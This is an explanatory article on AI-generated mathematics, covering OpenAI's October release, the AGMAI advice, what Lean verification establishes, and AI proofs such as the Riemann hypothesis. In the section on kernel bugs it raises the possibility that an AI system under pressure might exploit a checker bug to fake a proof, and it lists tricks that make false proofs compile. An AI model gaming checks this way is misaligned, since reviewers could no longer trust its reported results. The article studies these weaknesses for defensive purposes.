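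The conjecture matters because it implies that several simple approximation methods are the best possible. For example, suppose a museum wants a guard at at least one end of every corridor. It can pick an unguarded corridor, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is covered. This never takes more than twice the minimum number of guards, since even the best plan needs at least one guard for each corridor picked. A companion paper proves that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

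*OpenAI Math Collection* describes this companion paper and several others as independent of the main proof. They use older, established hardness results, so an error in the proof of the conjecture would not affect them. The collection also marks the family as having a Lean formalisation, but this does not mean that Lean has checked every paper in it.

### The Advisory Group and its recommendations

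Well before October, mathematicians had objected to the way AI companies published results. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, reports that nearly 8,000 had endorsed the statement "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" by September 22. The statement called on mathematicians and the companies to deal with the problems urgently. In response, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join.

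The result was the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports that the group announced itself on September 21, the same day as OpenAI's statement about Navier–Stokes.

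Hairer accepted that companies could ignore the group or use it for publicity. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor scholarship if they refused to explain how to do better. Jerome Buzzi replied under his post that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested.

AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29, after more than 600 people had answered its call for views. It begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The August results illustrate one advantage of open access, since Alpöge could test OpenAI's achievement only because he had a capable model of his own. OpenAI replied, in effect, that it needs to test unreleased models on mathematics to build better tools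 for mathematicians, and that it is working to release this one. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request.

The rest of the advice assumes that the testing will continue. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, they should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody fully understands it, the company should improve the paper before releasing it and then support efforts to understand it.

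On October 24, in a guest post on Tao's blog, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, wrote that OpenAI's papers can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. Their assessment bears on two of the group's points:

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Do not test advanced problems on private models | Tried about 4,000 on an unreleased model |
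| Search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas | Published a protocol for citations, but some were still incomplete |
| Write each proof like a conventional paper | Released some papers that are hard to understand |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said it was looking at community-hosted alternatives |
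| Record later changes to papers | Kept a public log of withdrawals and repairs |
| Give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average for computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains unchecked | Formalised the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts and warned about the rest |
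| Say how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published an overview of the results and the total number of problems tried |
| Fund human understanding, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who receives the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, and AGMAI had also asked companies to publish significant results as soon as possible. Some of the shortcomings may come from haste, particularly in the Lean files, which take time to produce. Haste is a weaker excuse for the problems with writing and citations. AGMAI argued that language models can easily and greatly improve both, so companies should do this work instead of leaving it to mathematicians.

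Publishing the number of problems tried was an improvement on August, when OpenAI disclosed no such figure. But the total of 4,000 does not show how many of the failures were about as hard as the successes, which is what AGMAI asked for. As far as Leech and colleagues knew, no one had confirmed by October 10 that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

Much of the remaining work falls on people outside OpenAI. Nellore and colleagues set up a public site where students, professors and enthusiasts can rewrite the papers, and asked for volunteers to review the changes. First Proof, which needed thirty specialists to grade 39 answers in June, gives a rough idea of how much expert time this could take. At the same rate, the 419 manuscripts without a Lean check would need more than 300 specialists, and many are probably longer than the June answers.

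## What does "checked in Lean" establish?

If Lean has checked a proof, specialists do not have to read every line to find out whether it is correct, but they do have to find out exactly what Lean checked. The code can be worthless even if it passes three of the four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, set out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 12, 2026 post on Xena, his blog about Lean. The formal statement must match the claim in the paper, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel.

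### Theorems as types, proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a *type*, which determines how you can use it. The number 3 has type `Nat`, short for natural number, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. A mathematical statement is also a type in Lean. A *term* of that type is a proof of the statement, so a false statement is a type with no terms.

For example, if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

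```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

`Prop` is the type of statements, and ∧ means "and". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. The arrow means the same as in `Nat → Nat`, so a proof of this theorem is a function that turns a proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P". The function on the second line takes a pair `h` and returns its second half followed by its first. If it returned `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the result would have the type P ∧ Q instead of Q ∧ P, and Lean would reject it.

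The kernel works out the type of a term and compares it with the statement. Part of this is calculation. Lean defines addition by two rules: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*k* + 1) is (*n* + *k*) + 1. The kernel can confirm `n + 0 = n` by applying the first rule, so `rfl` is a complete proof. It can't confirm `0 + n = n` this way, because neither rule applies unless *n* is written as 0 or as *k* + 1. That statement needs induction (*Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, university course notes).

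People and language models usually write long proofs as instructions, such as `omega` or `ring`, rather than as terms. Lean turns these instructions into a term for the kernel to check. Nobody has to trust the instructions, the editor or the model, because a mistake in any of them should produce a term with the wrong type.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

*Statement fidelity* is whether the formal statement means what the paper claims in words. Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. His version leaves out "positive". It compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

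A false statement does limited harm, since nobody should be able to prove it. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and this looks like a one-line proof of it:

```
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun hp => absurd hp Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
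```

The mistake is in the arrows, which should be the symbol for "and". As it stands, the theorem is that there are numbers *p* and *q* that add up to *n* if both are prime. The proof uses 0 for both. Zero is not prime, so the condition is not met and their sum does not have to equal *n*. The theorem would be just as true for odd numbers, and it contains no information about primes. The proof is valid, so any checker will accept it.

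Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, tested six tricks of this general kind. All six files compile:

| What the file appears to prove | How | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The numbers belong to a system whose only number is 0 | Reading the statement |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The file redefines the plus sign | Reading the definitions |
| 1 is prime | The definition of "prime" leaves out the condition that a prime is at least 2 | Reading the definitions |
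| 2 + 2 = 5 | The file adds it as an axiom | Listing the axioms |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The proof is `sorry` | Lean's warning, or listing the axioms |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The file switches off the kernel's check | Running the stored proof through a kernel again |

The three that only a reader can catch also passed a second kernel, written independently of the official one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the intended statement.

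#### The audit of the October release

Buzzard found a more basic mismatch in OpenAI's October release. By his count, 290 of the results come with Lean code, but in about 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra, with no restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still considers impressive.

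Buzzard says OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It supplied the files as Lean code to go with the papers, and he suspects it published before finishing some of them. But Signal Desk's figure of 300 manuscripts with formalised main results now looks too high. Buzzard adds that nobody has systematically run his four tests on the rest of the release, although he has no reason to expect failures.

#### When Mathlib lacks the definitions

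A short statement can depend on a long chain of definitions. Experts have checked the definitions in Mathlib, but some statements need definitions that it does not yet contain. For example, the Hodge conjecture in geometry needs the cycle class map. Buzzard looked at a Lean statement of the conjecture, which relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The startup Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in November. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. These definitions cover the 26 sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families on the list and are mostly missing from Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked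 the definitions carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system managed to prove it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove. If the definition of "simple" accidentally excluded the difficult groups, the system could still prove the theorem, but it would be much weaker than the real one.

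### Does the code compile?

Code compiles if Lean can process every file without an error. Checking this can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He said he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He recommends working in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files.

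Old proofs can stop compiling when Lean changes. *The Footprint Moved* reports what the AI agents that write the website Artificial Wasteland found when they asked Buzzard's questions about its 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, although nobody had edited them. The agents repaired the proofs without changing any theorem's statement. Authors can avoid this problem by recording which release they used. The agents also found 13 claims on the website that went beyond what the Lean files proved.

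### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean's editor puts two blue ticks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. But The Lean Language Reference warns that the ticks appear even when the proof relies on an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`. They also appear here:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem wrong_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms wrong_sum
```

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The kernel is right to accept this proof, because the theorem does follow from the axiom. The last line exposes the assumption by making Lean list every axiom behind the theorem, which here includes `shortcut`. Most ordinary proofs use no axioms beyond three standard ones: equivalent statements count as equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and related objects can be merged into one. If the proof or anything it depends on uses `sorry`,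 the list includes `sorryAx`.

Checking the list of axioms a proof uses is enough if the author is honest. But a Lean file can run programs while Lean reads it, and these can change what the symbols in a theorem mean or add a theorem that the kernel never checked. The Lean manual therefore treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a program called *comparator*.

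With comparator, someone trustworthy first writes the statement in a separate challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. In an example from de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the challenge is to provide a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution provides 38. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the finished proof, and checks it outside the sandbox, where the solution's own programs cannot interfere. According to Reservoir, the online index of Lean packages, a pass guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. A file that redefined the plus sign would fail because its statement would no longer match the challenge.

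Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file matches the paper. In OpenAI's code for the paper on Lech's conjecture, the theorem in the challenge file is the corollary.

#### The right theorem with a different proof

Lean code can prove a paper's theorem without checking the paper's own proof. If an AI system cannot translate one of the proof's steps, it may find another argument, and Lean accepts any valid one. OpenAI's September result about the equations of fluid flow says that solutions can blow up, or stop being well-behaved after a finite time. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's proof of this does not correspond to the Lean version.

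Bastounis and his co-authors also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. By their measure, this is even harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Their theorem covers all possible texts, so it gives no reason to suspect one particular translation. The mismatch also doesn't refute the Navier–Stokes result, which is true if the formal statement is right. It matters more to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its steps, since Lean has not checked the written version.

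### Does the proof exploit a bug?

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The disproof was invalid, even though the file contained no `sorry` and both Lean's kernel and *nanoda*, an independent checker, accepted it.

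In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the problem to how the kernel handled certain definitions of new types. If part of a definition had no effect on the data, the kernel dropped that part without checking it, so it could accept an invalid definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. De Moura's team had a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

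Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, and Kumar's file passed only in a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that his model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Comparator would have been no protection either, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

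Other people were finding bugs at the same time, often with AI. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another kernel bug, and a release on July 22 fixed it. That bug did not affect comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). In September, Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a tiny false proof with ticks next to it. The proof exploited an error in how Lean cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel's rules.

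#### Are independent checkers worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the Collatz episode exposed a weakness in Lean's design. In Isabelle, only a small protected part of the program can create theorems, so it doesn't need to store complete proofs. Lean stores them so that other programs can check them again. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that storing them makes the kernel more complicated and has achieved little. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

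Two days later, however, de Moura had evidence that a second checker can stop errors the first one misses. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, whereas Paulson had asked for a false proof that people might have believed. Kumar's file needed two different bugs to get past both checkers, and users with an up-to-date nanoda were safe.

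A mathematician is also unlikely to run into these bugs by accident. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the bad definition, so Kumar's file had to bypass the front end and send the definition straight to the kernel. The greater worry is that an AI system under pressure to deliver a proof would look for a bug instead. On December 3, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked.

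#### Checkers with their own proofs

Joachim Breitner, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, responded to the summer's bugs with a checker called con-leche. Claude wrote it in Lean under his supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are mathematical sets that fit all of them. No sets can fit `False`, so con-leche can never accept it as a theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, con-leche was one of the first tools people used to test it.

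Three things could still go wrong. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in the kernel could have let a flaw through. The proof also assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. And the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a version called con-ron, written in the programming language Rust, and to prove that the two versions match. Lean now comes with both, along with nanoda and a fourth external checker, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all.

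Even a perfect checker is only as reliable as the logic it implements. Most mathematicians learn set theory as their foundation, while Lean uses *type theory*, which rules out paradoxes by treating certain self-referring expressions as errors of grammar. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales points to 1997 work by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate each system into a version of the other. Translating type theory into set theory requires an extra assumption, that there are infinite sets too large for the usual axioms to produce.

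*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) made the connection more precise for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which cover a large part of ordinary mathematics. Lean's logic can prove such a statement exactly when set theory can prove it with the added assumption that infinitely many of those very large sets exist. A mathematician who accepts that version of set theory therefore has no extra reason to distrust Lean's logic on these statements.

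### Autoformalisation and Fermat's Last Theorem

Before 2026, people did most formalisation by hand. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and came to around 500,000 lines. *Autoformalisation* means having an AI system write the formal version of an ordinary paper or textbook. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem this way, but people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. In May 2026 a team at Meta released formal versions of 26 textbooks, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that these versions were full of errors.

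On September 4 Anthropic announced that Claude had produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took 11 days in August and ran on Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher with a group at Columbia University, had built with three colleagues. The group's laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, so that many agents can work on different branches at once. The proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib.

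Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and it passed. He explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the code follows a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Claude's own argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. That is enough, because others had already formalised the theorem for a class of exponents that includes every odd prime below 37.

Buzzard had been 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, so in his view the formal proof added essentially nothing to mathematics, but he was excited by what it showed about autoformalisation. If AI can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, it may soon be able to check new papers as mathematicians write them. By November 9 Anthropic had cut the time to 30 hours. People were getting used to such results, though, and the blog Computational Complexity remarked that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had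 attracted little attention.

A check is worth more when the proof is in doubt. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. It needed repairs and grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal proof confirmed it in November 2026. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Buzzard expects machines will also find incomplete arguments in his field, where some papers rely on results "known to the experts".

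Mathematicians can now do this for their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the analyst Mitchell Taylor (2026), not to be confused with Wiles's collaborator Richard Taylor, says he was probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in 2025. About ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that a formal statement matched his theorem. Within a month of starting in 2026, he and a co-author had formalised two of their papers with AI. He uses Lean to verify one part of a long argument before taking risks with the next.

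### Should everything be formalised quickly?

Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales. In September, Jared Lichtman of Stanford University launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code", and he has asked mathematicians to imagine the next trillion lines.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven formalisation experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, object to the speed but not the goal. They argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal version is valuable only if people can build on it, for example by generalising a lemma or finding a better definition. They expect Claude's 13 million lines of code to have little lasting value, and Anthropic acknowledges in its technical report that the code is not in a form Mathlib would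 accept.

The best evidence Avigad and his co-authors give comes from the formalisation of the sphere-packing theorem. A group of mathematicians was carefully formalising the proof in 8 dimensions when Math Inc. used AI to complete the formalisation in February 2026. The group tried to clean up the AI's code, but found it easier to throw it away and write a good version, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and his co-authors also fear that a poor formalisation can be worse than none, because it could discourage people from doing the work properly. Thurston's rapid results on foliations similarly drove other people out of that field.

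The objection is weaker where the truth of a theorem is uncertain. Helfgott's readers needed to know whether his 500 pages were right, and a formal proof settled that, even if nobody ever reuses it. A field can also have both formalised papers and a reusable library. While Taylor and others autoformalised their papers, Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a library for their field, Banach lattice theory, and covered its core within two months.

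The strongest reason to build good libraries may be that they make the fast proofs easier to trust. A reader has only a few lines to check if a theorem uses definitions that experts have already checked, but if every project generates its own, someone has to check thousands of lines to know what the theorem states. Size is also becoming a problem for the software that checks proofs. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running external checkers can't handle projects this large.

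### Novelty, significance and understanding

If the formal statement matches the theorem, the proof uses only standard axioms, and several independent checkers accept it, a Lean proof is better evidence that the theorem is true than a referee's report. But Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new. It would accept a solution to Erdős problem 397 even if nobody had noticed the olympiad version. Passing the check doesn't show that a result is significant either, since Lean would accept a proof of `2 + 2 = 4` just as it would a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

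A successful check also does not give anyone an understanding of the proof. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He considers that he knows a result only after he has studied it and convinced himself. Avigad and his co-authors have little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is correct, partly because of the Lean proof, but they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

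Taylor thinks that formalising a theorem to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the person doing it has to find the best way to state the theorem and the most efficient way to prove it. When an AI system does that work, the mathematician still learns that the theorem is true but misses most of that understanding.

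## What did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settle?

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain from beginning to end. By the next day there was little doubt that it was correct.

### Why the hypothesis matters

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every zero of the zeta function with real part between 0 and 1 lies on the line where the real part is 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x*. If a zero has real part β, its wave grows roughly like $x^\beta$. Since the zeros are symmetric about the line, any zero to the left of it has a partner on the right with a larger wave. The error is therefore as small as possible when every zero is on the line.

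Few number theorists doubted the hypothesis. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that computers had located more than ten trillion zeros, all on the critical line, and that thousands of published results assume the rest are there too. A proof in 2026 was much more surprising than the truth of the hypothesis. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't tackle the problem. Tao predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

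### What Alpöge released

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code that he had produced with Claude. Maier reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, in 17 million lines with no comments. That is nearly seven times the length of Mathlib and probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

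There was no paper. Alpöge wrote in the note that a version in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages, and that he thought it too unreadable to post. Three days later he admitted that the page count was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

The claim itself takes up only two of the files, as one can see in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive. They contain five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four concern the Dirichlet *L*-functions, whose coefficients follow a repeating pattern. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives

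$$L(s,\chi_4) = 1 - \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} - \frac{1}{7^s} + \cdots$$

This function contains information about how the odd primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Alpöge's theorems show that, for every Dirichlet *L*-function, all zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1 lie on the same line.

### Checking it in a day

The formal statement was the easiest part to check, because it was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described adding it, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit Alpöge's proof. It is short:

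```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, then *s* has real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or one of the easily located zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but Mathlib has to assign it one.

Lean users then applied Buzzard's four tests. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. The community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. At the University of Waterloo, Michael Rubinstein found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports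 that the independent checker nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A sceptic might have worried that some of the code skips Lean's usual front-end checks and relies on the kernel alone, since Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had got through by going straight to the kernel. But several independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability. A sceptic might also have worried that some of the slowest runs, including the comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for, were unfinished on November 22, though no check had rejected the proof by then.

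Another test of the result doesn't rely on anyone's definition of the zeta function. According to *Robin's inequality*, the divisors of every whole number *n* above 5,040 add up to less than $e^{\gamma} n \ln\ln n$, where γ is about 0.577. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just above the limit of about 19,237. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and Maier reports that volunteers derived it by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation. The combined proof passed comparator. If Mathlib's statement had accidentally been too weak, it could hardly have led to an inequality as strong as the real hypothesis.

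Another proof that appeared on November 20 had the opposite problem, in that specialists could follow the argument but could not be sure it was right. This was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, posted by Ravi Vakil, that was human-written and meant for human readers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

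### The main idea

Alpöge's argument has an analytic half, which turns a bound on primes into a statement about zeros, and a much harder arithmetic half, which proves the bound. The analytic half starts from this function:

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\ln y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

Here Λ(*n*) is ln *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The sum gives each prime power a weight, and the other terms subtract the sum's expected size. For *y* = 10, the sum is about 9.11 and its expected size is about 7.25, so *G*(10) is about 1.86. The constant ln 2π accounts for 1.84 of this, and the remaining 0.02 comes almost entirely from the zeros in the strip. If those zeros are all on the line, the remainder is never much more than 0.046√*y*, which is about 0.15 for *y* = 10.

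*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps. The first bounds a combination of sums like *G*, keeping it below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ for any small ε and all *x* from *Y* to $Y^{3/2}$, for some arbitrarily large values of *Y*.

The second step shows that a zero to the right of the line would produce a wave that rises above the ceiling. If a zero had real part 0.6, for example, its wave would grow like $x^{0.6}$ and eventually exceed the ceiling, which is $x^{0.59}$ when ε = 0.01. A ceiling is enough without a matching floor, because the wave oscillates and so must rise as well as fall. The wave also has to remain in the combination, and it does because the weights are positive, so copies of the same wave cannot cancel. The third step uses symmetry to rule out zeros to the left of the line.

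The ceiling comes from a relative of *Stepanov's method*, which can prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. To limit the number of solutions, one builds a polynomial that has a repeated root at each of them, as $(x-1)^3$ has a triple root at 1. For a given degree, the limit is tighter when each root repeats more often. For example, a polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a triple root, there are at most four solutions.

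Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeats with a long chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns a function with one set of symmetries into a function with another. The number of lifts is about the square root of the length of the prime sum, so a sum up to a million needs about 1,000. Proving that this gives the ceiling also takes tools from several other parts of number theory, and nobody has yet written out that part for human readers.

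### Explaining the proof

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it covers only the zeta function. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a single inequality, (M), and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. Inequality (M) is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, so it serves the same purpose as the ceiling above. Rubinstein works out the simplest case in full and reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright.

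On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. A more readable version has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's team checked the compact version with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. As Alpöge had expected, most of his code was unnecessary. The length of the first version was therefore a poor guide to how difficult the proof would be to explain.

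On December 2, Holtz (2026) simplified the analytic half further in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. She showed that it is enough to bound an average over the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, so the ceiling doesn't have to hold at every point of a window. But she did not derive the arithmetic bound either, so her account stops at roughly the same place as Rubinstein's.

The proof interested many mathematicians. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it.

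The breadth of the argument may be a greater obstacle than its length. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used software to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields. By this measure, the Riemann proof was the broadest. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of its links connected different fields. These figures are rough, because the software classified whole files by their names and contents. A similar classifier, used for the interactive map, matched a language model's reading only about half the time. Still, if the proof is even roughly this broad, few specialists will have the background to follow all of it alone.

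On the first day, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he thought mathematicians would not be satisfied with the Lean code and that extracting the ideas would take years. Sernau shortened the code five days later, which gives some reason to hope it will be quicker, but someone still has to turn the shorter code into an explanation.

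### An AI proof that experts understand

In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and the proof has a Lean certificate. Aaronson reported in a post that month, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

The conjecture is about low-degree formulas that take yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. If the value varies appreciably from one set of inputs to another, at least one input must noticeably influence it. This limits quantum computers, because the chance that one answers "yes" after looking up a few bits of data is such a formula. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, put its value into the formula and repeat until the result hardly varies. So a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions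 about random data with exponentially fewer lookups than an ordinary one.

Both proofs have passed Lean's checks, so mathematicians can rely on either theorem. Experts who have followed the Aaronson–Ambainis proof can also ask where it is wasteful, or whether the same argument works for other formulas. So far, experts can ask these questions about only the analytic half of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

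### Using the theorem and reusing the method

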